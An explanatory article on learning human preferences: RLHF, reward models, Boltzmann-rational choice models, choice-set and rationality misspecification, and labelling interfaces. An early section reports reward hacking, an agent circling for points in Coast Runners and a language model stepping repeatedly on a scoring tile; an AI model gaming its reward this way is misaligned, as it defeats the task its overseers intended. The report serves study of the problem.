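# Learning human preferences from interaction and from passively observed feedback

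## What passive and interactive learning of preferences are

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's behavior to estimate what they want. That behavior includes which answer they pick, what they click, how they perform a task, and when they take over from a machine. The estimate then guides how a system behaves. In passive learning, the system learns from behavior it did not prompt, such as old ratings or last year's chat logs. In interactive learning, the system's actions or questions affect which human signals it receives next. For example, if a robot arm swings too close to a laptop and the owner shoves the arm away, the robot's movement has prompted a signal it can learn from.

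### Why engineers do not simply write the wishes down

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the attempt was, and it shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. Its reward function, the rule that gives every outcome or course of action a number for how much the person wants it, returns a high number when the room is near 70°F and a low one when it is not. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. At first the policy flips the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

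For some tasks, it is hard to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to take sensor readings as input, and it is not clear how to express "clean" or "scrambled" in those terms. Part of the difficulty is that users have only an implicit understanding of the task, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). They can recognize a clean table without being able to list what makes it clean.

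An engineer can always write down a rough substitute, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. DeepMind (2020) retells a case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which a software agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which was meant to encourage it towards the finish. It could earn the most reward by going in circles and hitting the same blocks, so it did that instead of racing. This problem, known as reward hacking, also occurs in newer systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a language model that kept stepping on and off a single scoring tile in a text version of a boat race.

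The alternative is to estimate the reward function from people. A reward model is a network trained on human feedback to do this. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the reward model is an estimate of it. Most methods assume that a true reward function exists, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it might not when people judge by taste and do so inconsistently.

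### The standard procedure

Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard way to train language models. RLHF assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note an exception. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it, although judging is easier again if the user also wants an explanation. RLHF has three steps.

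1. Collect comparisons. The system produces two samples of behaviour and a person says which is better. For Christiano and colleagues the samples were video clips one to two seconds long, and the person could also call them equal or decline to compare them. With a language model, the samples are answers to the same prompt.
2. Fit a reward model. Engineers adjust a network until the numbers it gives to the samples agree with the choices people made. People slip, and close calls can go either way, so the fit treats a choice as more probable the larger the gap in reward, never as certain.
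3. Train the policy. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward model in the place of a hand-written reward function. The policy produces fresh behaviour, the reward model scores it, and the policy moves towards what scores well.

The third step is designed so that people see very little of it, because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would cost far too much. The reward model uses a modest number of human judgements to score a very large number of attempts. It also lets people judge only the result, without working out which of many small actions led to it.

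Language models need an extra precaution. They enter the third step with a great deal of ability from earlier training, and a policy that chases the score without limit can lose it. The usual objective, as Lambert gives it, therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy π, and r the reward model's score. E is the average over answers. KL measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

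Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. They also describe three steps, but divide them differently. The first is collecting demonstrations (a demonstration is a person's own performance of a task, here an answer written by a contractor). The second combines comparisons and the reward model, and the third is reinforcement learning. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparisons 33,000, while reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Training procedures have since grown longer, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, some of which take their reward from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

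Leike and colleagues describe a division of labour that has lasted, in which one part of the system learns what to achieve and another learns how to achieve it. This division makes comparisons replaceable, because a reward model can also learn from a click, a demonstration or a physical push, with little change needed to the policy training that follows.

RLHF can be more or less interactive. Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at the same time, so people kept receiving clips of the system's latest behaviour, and the algorithm picked the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. Ouyang and colleagues could have repeated the last two steps indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A team that trains on comparisons downloaded from somebody else does much the same calculations but has no influence over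 what data is collected. Practitioners prefer on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the system that is being trained, although Lambert notes in a chapter on preference data that they often settle for data from the same family of models.

### Three questions in place of one scale

It is tempting to line up all these methods between "passive observation" at one end and "rich interaction" at the other. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, draw a contrast of roughly this kind, with annotators labelling static, isolated queries on one side and users talking to a model about their own concerns on the other. The contrast is real, but several things change at once between the two sides. At least three questions are tangled up in it:

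- Influence: do the learner's actions affect which signals it gets?
- Content: how much does one signal reveal about what the person wants?
- Intent: did the person mean to inform the learner?

A system has some influence over the feedback it receives if people are reacting to its current behaviour, and more if it also picks the questions. The word "passive" is ambiguous here because it can also describe the person giving feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way, for a labeller who watches behaviour without taking part. In that sense, someone comparing clips for Christiano and colleagues is passive, even though the system that chose the clips is learning interactively. Both descriptions are correct, since one is about the person's role and the other is about the system's.

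*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts with every reward function a person might have and uses each signal to rule out those it does not fit. In its example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, without knowing how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, about dirt, and about reaching the goal. If the person is shown one path over the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, and chooses the one around it, that choice rules out the reward functions that favor walking over the rug. It doesn't show how important the goal is, since both paths get there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, because the person could have taken any path, including one that ended somewhere else.

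What a reward model can learn from feedback depends on how the engineer processes it as well as on what the person says. Metz and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers, programs that turn a remark into −1, 0 or +1. If a person writes a careful paragraph of criticism, the reward model receives only a −1. Comparisons can lose detail in a similar way. In one early interface that Lambert describes, labellers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

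Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information they leak without meaning to. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody wants them that way, even though nobody lined them up to inform a robot. This is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that carries information about preferences but was not intended as feedback. Metz and colleagues use "implicit" differently, for anything that needs interpreting before a machine can use it, so a deliberate spoken remark counts. Intent matters when estimating preferences because someone who is trying to teach may act differently from someone who just wants the job done. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat intent as something to know before choosing a model of the person.

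### Five cases

The three questions come apart once they meet particular signals.

| Case | Influence | Content | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid annotator chooses between two answers | Yes, if the answers come from the system in training; none with a ready-made data set | Low: one answer beats one other | Yes |
| A log of clicks | None, for a system trained on the finished log | Low | No |
| A filmed demonstration | None | High: a whole course of action | Depends on whom the person had in mind |
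| A hand pushes a robot arm aside | Yes | Middling to high: where the arm should go, and when it went wrong | Unclear: the person may only want the arm out of the way |
| A chat user's complaint, used for training months later | None | High: what was wrong, often with the remedy | Meant for the assistant in the chat, not for the later learner |

Logged clicks can be similar to annotators' choices. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert the companies train on which one the user selected. Both kinds of choice show only that one option was preferred to the others on display, all of which may have been poor. They differ in intent, because the annotator is paid to judge and the user wanted a picture.

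A system that learns from video cannot choose what it sees. It cannot request another demonstration of an awkward step, or the same task in a messier kitchen. The person in the video may or may not have meant to teach. Someone may film themselves loading a dishwasher to teach a robot, and a security camera may record the same person loading it in a hurry. The two recordings could look similar but need to be interpreted differently. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

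The push is a correction, a person's change to what the system is doing or has just produced, and it would not have happened had the arm been elsewhere. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws two kinds of evidence from a correction. How the person moves the arm shows that they prefer the new motion to the one it replaced, and the timing of the correction allows comparisons among the robot's actions just before it. A correction can still leave much of what the person wants unknown. In the rug example, a nudge off the rug provides no information about the goal, because every corrected path ends at the goal anyway.

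A user's complaint, such as "Could you provide more details?" or an objection that the third step of a calculation is wrong, is far more informative than a click. Jin and colleagues train a model on such messages, which they take from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations that people had already held with ChatGPT. Although those conversations were interactive, the model Jin and colleagues train took no part in them and learns from them passively, because it cannot ask which details a user was missing or try again and see whether the user is satisfied.

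The complaint doesn't fit on a single scale from passive observation to rich interaction, because its content is rich but its influence is that of passive feedback. The reverse holds when an annotator compares new clips from the system being trained. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, but it answers a query the system has just generated.

This overlap also makes it hard to interpret claims that interaction works better. Suppose a robot that learned from pushes suits its owner better than one that learned from a click log. The pushes responded to the robot's own behaviour, and each also conveyed more information than a click, so the result does not show which difference helped. Developers need to know which of the three properties matters, and when, to decide what feedback to collect. If content matters most, old complaints may be nearly as useful as live ones, and they are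 much cheaper. If influence matters most, a large archive is a poor substitute for a few hours with a person who can react to what the system is doing now. If intent matters most, it may be worth asking people to teach, even when feedback from their unprompted behaviour is plentiful and free.

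## How a human act becomes evidence about preferences

A push and a complaint have little in common, so a system that learns from both needs a general account of how people's acts depend on what they want. The broadest account in use is reward-rational choice, from Jeon and colleagues, which treats every act as a choice. The person could have done something else, and probably did what they did because it led to a result they preferred. The designer must specify two things before learning starts.

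Treating a human act as evidence about preferences requires a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set is the set of options the system assumes the person was choosing between. An annotator sees the options on a screen, but somebody giving a demonstration chooses from all the ways they could have done the task, which nobody has listed. The grounding function maps a human signal to the system behaviour it stands for. A reward function cannot score a sentence or a hand on an off switch until the grounding function links it to something the robot could do.

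### The formula

With both in place, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) )

Here r is the reward function, ψ is the grounding function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If a signal stands for several courses of action, the formula uses their average reward. The rationality parameter β (unrelated to the β that sets the drift penalty in RLHF) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. At β = 1, an option worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

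To justify the exponentials, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, many patterns of choice fit this description. The formula is the one that adds no further assumption (technically, it has the highest entropy), and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. The formula therefore suits an observer who knows how good someone's choices are on average but not how they go wrong.

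The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the act how probable each candidate reward function is. It multiplies each function's previous probability by the probability of the act under that function, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### One rug, several acts

Suppose a robot has to get to the other side of a room with a rug in the middle. It can cross the rug, go around it or stop, and it does not know whether the owner would mind it crossing the rug.

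| | Across | Around | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the rug does not matter | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward if the rug matters | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Going around is worth 2 whether or not the rug matters, because the robot still arrives, though slightly late. Stopping is useless if the rug doesn't matter, but better than trampling it if it does. Let β be 1, and let the robot start with a belief of 0.5 that the rug matters. Apart from division, the calculation needs only the exponentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09.

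| What the owner does | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it does not | New belief that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "around" over "across" | 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09) = 0.27 | 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77 |
| Demonstrates "around" with all three options open | 7.39 / (1 + 7.39 + 2.72) = 0.67 | 7.39 / (20.09 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.26 | 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.26) = 0.72 |
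| Stops a robot that is about to cross | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73 | 1 / (1 + 20.09) = 0.05 | 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05) = 0.94 |

How much an act reveals depends on what the person turned down. The owner ends up with the same path in the comparison and the demonstration, but the robot learns slightly less from the demonstration because the demonstrator also turned down the chance to stop. Stopping is more attractive to someone who cares about the rug, so turning it down is slight evidence that the owner doesn't care about it. (This example assumes that the owner wants the robot to arrive, which a demonstration would otherwise help to show.) Stopping the robot is the strongest evidence of the three, although the result is worse than going around whether or not the owner cares about the rug. An owner who didn't care would be giving up three points for nothing, and would do that about one time in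 twenty.

Other signals fit the same pattern once they have a choice set and a grounding function.

In a **correction**, the choice set is every push the owner could have given. Jeon and colleagues' grounding function bends the planned path smoothly through the point the owner pushed the robot to, while keeping both ends fixed. Because the ends are fixed, stopping is not an option, and a push off the rug amounts to choosing "around" over "across". Belief rises to 0.77, before any allowance for clumsy pushing.

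**Language.** The choice set is the instructions the owner might have given, and each stands for all the behaviour consistent with it. "Keep off the rug" covers going around and stopping, with an average reward of 1.5 if the rug matters and 1 if it does not. Suppose the only alternative was "get to the other side", which covers crossing and going around and averages 1 if the rug matters and 2.5 if it does not. The probability that the owner says "keep off the rug" is then 0.62 if the rug matters and 0.18 if it does not, and the belief that it matters again comes to 0.77. Considering the instructions the owner did not give also prevents some silly readings. Standing still literally obeys "keep off the rug", but an owner who wanted that could have said "stop".

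Jeon and colleagues treat praise as standing for what the robot did and blame as standing for what the person expected it to do. If the owner expected the robot to cross and praises it for going around, belief rises to 0.77. If the owner expected it to go around, both options have the same reward and the praise carries no information. In practice, people praise less consistently than this model assumes.

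When the evidence is the state of a room, the choice set is the states the room could have been in, and each stands for the past behaviour that would have produced it. A spotless rug beside a worn strip of floor suggests that people have been walking around the rug. If the only other possibility was a worn rug, a single past walk again gives 0.77.

The push, the praise and the worn floor all give 0.77 because each reduces to the same choice between "around" and "across". The instruction instead compares averages over several courses of action, and its figure matches the others only after rounding. The kind of signal matters only if it changes the alternatives or what they stand for. The likelihoods of several signals can be multiplied if the signals are independent given the reward function. If the owner chooses "around" over "across" and later stops a robot that is about to cross, belief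 reaches 0.98.

Independence can fail when several kinds of feedback are available, since choosing one kind means passing up the others. If the owner could have pushed the robot around the rug but stopped it anyway, stopping supports a belief of 0.87 rather than 0.94. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot that took account of the unused kinds of feedback ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored them. But when the simulated person had picked the kind of feedback at random, treating that choice as evidence made the robot's estimate worse.

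### What the person could have done

The calculation so far assumes the robot knows which options the owner had. Suppose a chair was blocking the rug during the demonstration, so that only "around" and "stop" were possible. The probability of going around is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 if the rug matters and 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 if it does not. Belief that the rug matters falls to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.88) = 0.45, while a robot that overlooked the chair would still arrive at 0.72. Going around, which earlier was evidence that the rug matters, is now slight evidence against it, because it beats stopping by two points for an owner who doesn't care about the rug and by only one for an owner who does.

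Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe the same mistake in a shop. The shelf holds two packs of peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one because its packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To see how much damage such mistakes do, Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot routes through grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could show and which routes the robot assumed the person could show. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew which routes the person could show. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

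| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person take the best route in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with large regret, the highest being 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes the person had. Someone with only bad routes available picks the one that touches slightly less lava. If all the alternatives the robot considers are shorter and touch less lava, it concludes that the person wants long routes and lava, when the person actually wants short routes that avoid lava.

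The chair example shows why the second row can be negative. If the rug matters, a robot that overlooks the chair ends up closer to the truth by luck, at 0.72 instead of 0.45. Overlooking the chair makes the robot less accurate only if the rug does not matter, in which case the owner would have walked straight across without the chair there.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large choice set, since this makes partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person always picks the best option available,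 a robot that overestimates the choice set can at worst become certain of a wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. Their own method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisy versions of it, and in that comparison the tilted cup looks like an attempt to keep it level.

These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. The coffee case belongs in the fourth row of the table, where the best option was unavailable to the person and a large choice set was harmful. When the set was too small, the average loss was only 0.04 in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. A large choice set looks reasonable if the person has good control of the task, but risky if they are struggling with a joystick.

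Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a small choice set makes a robot cautious, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot overconfident. The proof treats each choice as either certain or impossible. When choices are noisy, removing an option can raise or lower belief. In the example above, dropping "stop" raised it from 0.72 to 0.77.

Watching for longer is a slow way to discover the choice set, because people rarely show their worst option. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

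### How reliable the person is

The robot was also given a β of 1. In the comparison between "around" and "across", a β of 0.1 would have moved its belief only to 0.54, and a β of 3 would have moved it to 0.95. A high β magnifies other mistakes. With a β of 3, the robot that misses the chair reaches a belief of 0.95, when the correct value is 0.49.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work usually set β to 1 or another constant for every kind of feedback. In their simulations, overestimating β did serious harm, while underestimating it did little. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices at any β. If they do make a mistake, its probability under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot confidently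 rejects the true reward function.

Ghosal and colleagues' remedy is to measure β separately for each kind of feedback, by giving people a known reward function and seeing how well they act on it. They tried this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered easy comparisons. Measuring β improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, where people were already close to perfect. The sample was small, and the method assumes that people pursue a goal they are given about as well as they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such calibration may be difficult outside the laboratory.

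### Errors that lean one way

A single β describes errors that depend only on how much reward is at stake. People also have consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of such biases. When the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate was sometimes worse than its initial belief. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the robot infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

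A person's bias can help a robot learn their preferences if the robot knows about the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching them provided almost no information about which one they had. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much they cared about speed, which provided about one bit of information out of a possible two. Exploiting a bias like this requires a precise model of it, which nobody has for real people. But in many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias and not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed the person's errors were random.

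Measuring β recovers part of the loss. Ghosal and colleagues found that it helped with simulated short-sightedness and with a bias towards the most intense moment of an experience, but not with a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of the person has to be. It proves that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the reward function inferred from demonstrations badly wrong. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that end up in the data, and there is no reason to expect real biases to follow that pattern. The paper also proves that the expected error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model, under two assumptions. The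 first is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch away. The second is that the data single out one reward function, which demonstrations often fail to do.

The proportional bound is consistent with Chan and colleagues' findings. A very short-sighted person differs greatly from the noisy planner the robot assumes, so the bound allows a large error. It also implies that better models of people should reduce the error gradually, even if they are imperfect.

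### Concepts the person and the model do not share

Even a careful and consistent person may act for reasons that the robot's reward function doesn't include. If the owner walks around the rug because the cat is asleep on it, and the reward function has a term for rugs but none for cats, the robot will wrongly infer that the owner prefers to avoid the rug.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which the person's picture of the world is simpler than the robot's. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks of buildings as solid obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows she can walk through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

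Rane and colleagues built maze puzzles in which blocks have pale notches that a person can walk through if they notice them. One program estimated only the person's reward function. Another also estimated whether the person understood the notches. In the hardest case, the person visited their favourite goal in only one of three mazes, because the other two required going through notches the person hadn't noticed. The reward-only program confidently inferred the wrong preferences, while the joint program inferred the right ones.

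A hundred human observers answered the same questions. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with at least 98% in the three easier ones. So people do make this kind of inference, though they also find it harder. The program had a considerable advantage because its designers had specified that notches were what a person might misunderstand, whereas in a real kitchen or office a person could misunderstand countless things.

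Alice's mistake could also count as a misjudged choice set, since she believed she couldn't take a route to the bakery that was open on the map. But if a robot models her concept and learns that she treats buildings as solid, it can predict her route in a part of town where it has never seen her, whereas a corrected list of routes applies only to one map.

### Tests and replacements from 2025 and 2026

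The formula also implies that the odds between two options depend only on their own rewards, not on what else is available. Researchers can test this without knowing anyone's true preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this property in 1960, and a later version of his example became standard. In it, commuters can take a car or a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should split the bus passengers without changing the number of drivers, but the formula predicts that some drivers will switch to the blue bus too. The rug example has the same weakness. If the robot lists going around to the left and going around to the right as separate options, each worth 2, a demonstration of either gives 0.66 instead of 0.72, even though nothing about the owner has changed.

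With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models for language models use. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. If each language model has a single score, its results against other models determine how often it should beat any particular rival. Between two versions of the same language model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted, so a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. A likely reason is that the two versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ.

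Visitors to the site see only two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges to test what happens when a near-copy of one answer is added. With all prompts pooled, the near-copy drew votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as in the bus example. Within individual prompts, the effect was clear for only two of the four judges.

It is uncertain how far this applies to reward models, which score one answer to one prompt instead of a whole language model. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect, 1.17, when people compared two summaries written by the same system, but the effect was not clear in the part of the data intended for training. If the effect is real, it matters most for on-policy data, where both answers come from the same model.

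Other work questions whether any single reward function lies behind the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. It also covers a proof that two-way comparisons cannot reveal how preferences vary across a group. Suppose one member of a household cares about the rug and another does not, and each answers half the questions. Their combined answers favor "around" over "across" 57% of the time, as would those of one person with a very mild preference. Telling these cases apart requires rankings of three or more options. *DPO Unchained* (2025) develops a theory of choice in which people may abstain when two options are too unlike to compare, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow.

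A more modest repair keeps the formula and lets β vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely it is that each choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and lower β for the suspicious ones. They tested this on questions with known right answers, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. With any fixed β, the trained model learned the bias and was right about 2% of the time. With a separate β for each label, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 42% before training. The gains depended on how well the language model detected each bias, with almost no improvement for the four types it could barely recognize.

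That result is impressive for errors that can be checked against a correct answer. Preferences usually have no correct answer, so the detector may mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism, but they argue that it is acceptable where decades of psychology show that people reason badly.

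All of this still assumes that the person has settled preferences and knows what they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the second assumption. Its simulated person chooses according to the formula but uses their current estimate of the reward, which approaches the true reward with experience. Their early choices are therefore weaker evidence of their preferences than their later ones.

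*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) challenges the first half by applying choice blindness to the labelling of training data. Choice blindness is an effect in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked for the one they rejected. The paper argues that the way a question is asked may partly create the preference that the answer appears to record. If so, r in the formula would depend on the choice set and the interface as well as on the person, and collecting more answers through the same interface would only increase the system's confidence in a preference the interface had helped to produce.

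## Labelled comparisons and the choice of what to ask

Most labelled feedback, meaning judgements that people give specifically for training, consists of comparisons. Each comparison records two answers and which one the labeller chose, but not why. If the rejected answer was longer, ruder and wrong about a date, only other comparisons can show which of these counted against it. The record also omits how much better the chosen answer was and how either would compare with other answers.

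The Bradley–Terry model, the two-option form of the choice formula, recovers scores from such choices. Two statisticians published it in 1952, and with β fixed at 1 it reads:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) )

If a reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that a person picks A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient 2.7 times as large. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit equally well.

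One label doesn't show how strong a preference is, but many labels together do. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting gap between A and B is 1, and if 99 do, it is 4.6. This works when the people who chose B slipped or hardly cared, but fails when they firmly prefer B, as it did for the household that disagreed about the rug.

### How companies collect comparisons

Disagreement on this scale is normal. The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though the company had selected and instructed them.

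Lambert describes a typical purchase of comparison data in 2026. A developer hires a data vendor, the two agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The developer throws out much of the early data while both sides settle what they want, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Labellers often use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Chat products also occasionally show users two answers to compare, or offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down.

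Some comparisons don't need a labeller. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. To teach a model to follow a formatting instruction, engineers can generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, and mark the first as preferred. AI systems also label many pairs, though developers of the latest models have not disclosed what share of the labels comes from AI rather than humans.

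Labellers tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, flattery, and good openings, and developers do not want to pass these habits on. Lambert mentions that it is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that is the person an answer can flatter.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that labellers interpret words like "helpful" and "harmless" differently, and that some override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system. The paper concludes that collecting preferences is a kind of survey design, in which the wording and the interface help determine the answers.

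### Making people fit the model

If the interface affects people's answers, a designer could use it to make their choices better match the algorithm's model of how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a game about driving a van across a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. People compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

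People can sensibly compare such clips in more than one way. Suppose that in one clip the van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, for a total of −2, and in another it drives straight towards the destination, for −3. Most algorithms assume that people follow the partial-return rule, which adds up the points within each clip and so favours the coin. Under the regret rule, people judge how much each decision gave up compared with the best possible play, and so prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the destination. If people follow the regret rule but the algorithm assumes partial return, it may learn that the squares on the way to the destination are valuable in themselves.

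The researchers told everyone the true points in advance, so they could calculate which clip each rule favoured. They gave the learning algorithm only the choices, not the points. They then tested three interventions, each against a control group.

In the first, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. This was a proof of concept, since a real designer doesn't know the reward function. In the second, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on most of them, before labelling 50 more. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

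Two follow-ups made the conditions harder. One taught people a rule in the van game, then collected their choices in a space game with different points. The other reworded the question and used a version of the van game in which tunnels led to random places. Because a good decision could now lead to a bad result, this follow-up also tested a third rule, expected return, which credits a clip for where the van happened to end up.

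| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the algorithm learn better reward functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantities on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
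| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The regret rule was the only one for which training in one game did not carry over to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to calculate and people also had to learn a second game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. People in the regret group also rated themselves less able to calculate the quantity they had learned. Another possible explanation is that training had little room to improve people's choices, because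 the untrained control group already came close to following the regret rule.

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In the tunnel game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage the expected-return rule, but it moved people significantly towards the regret rule.

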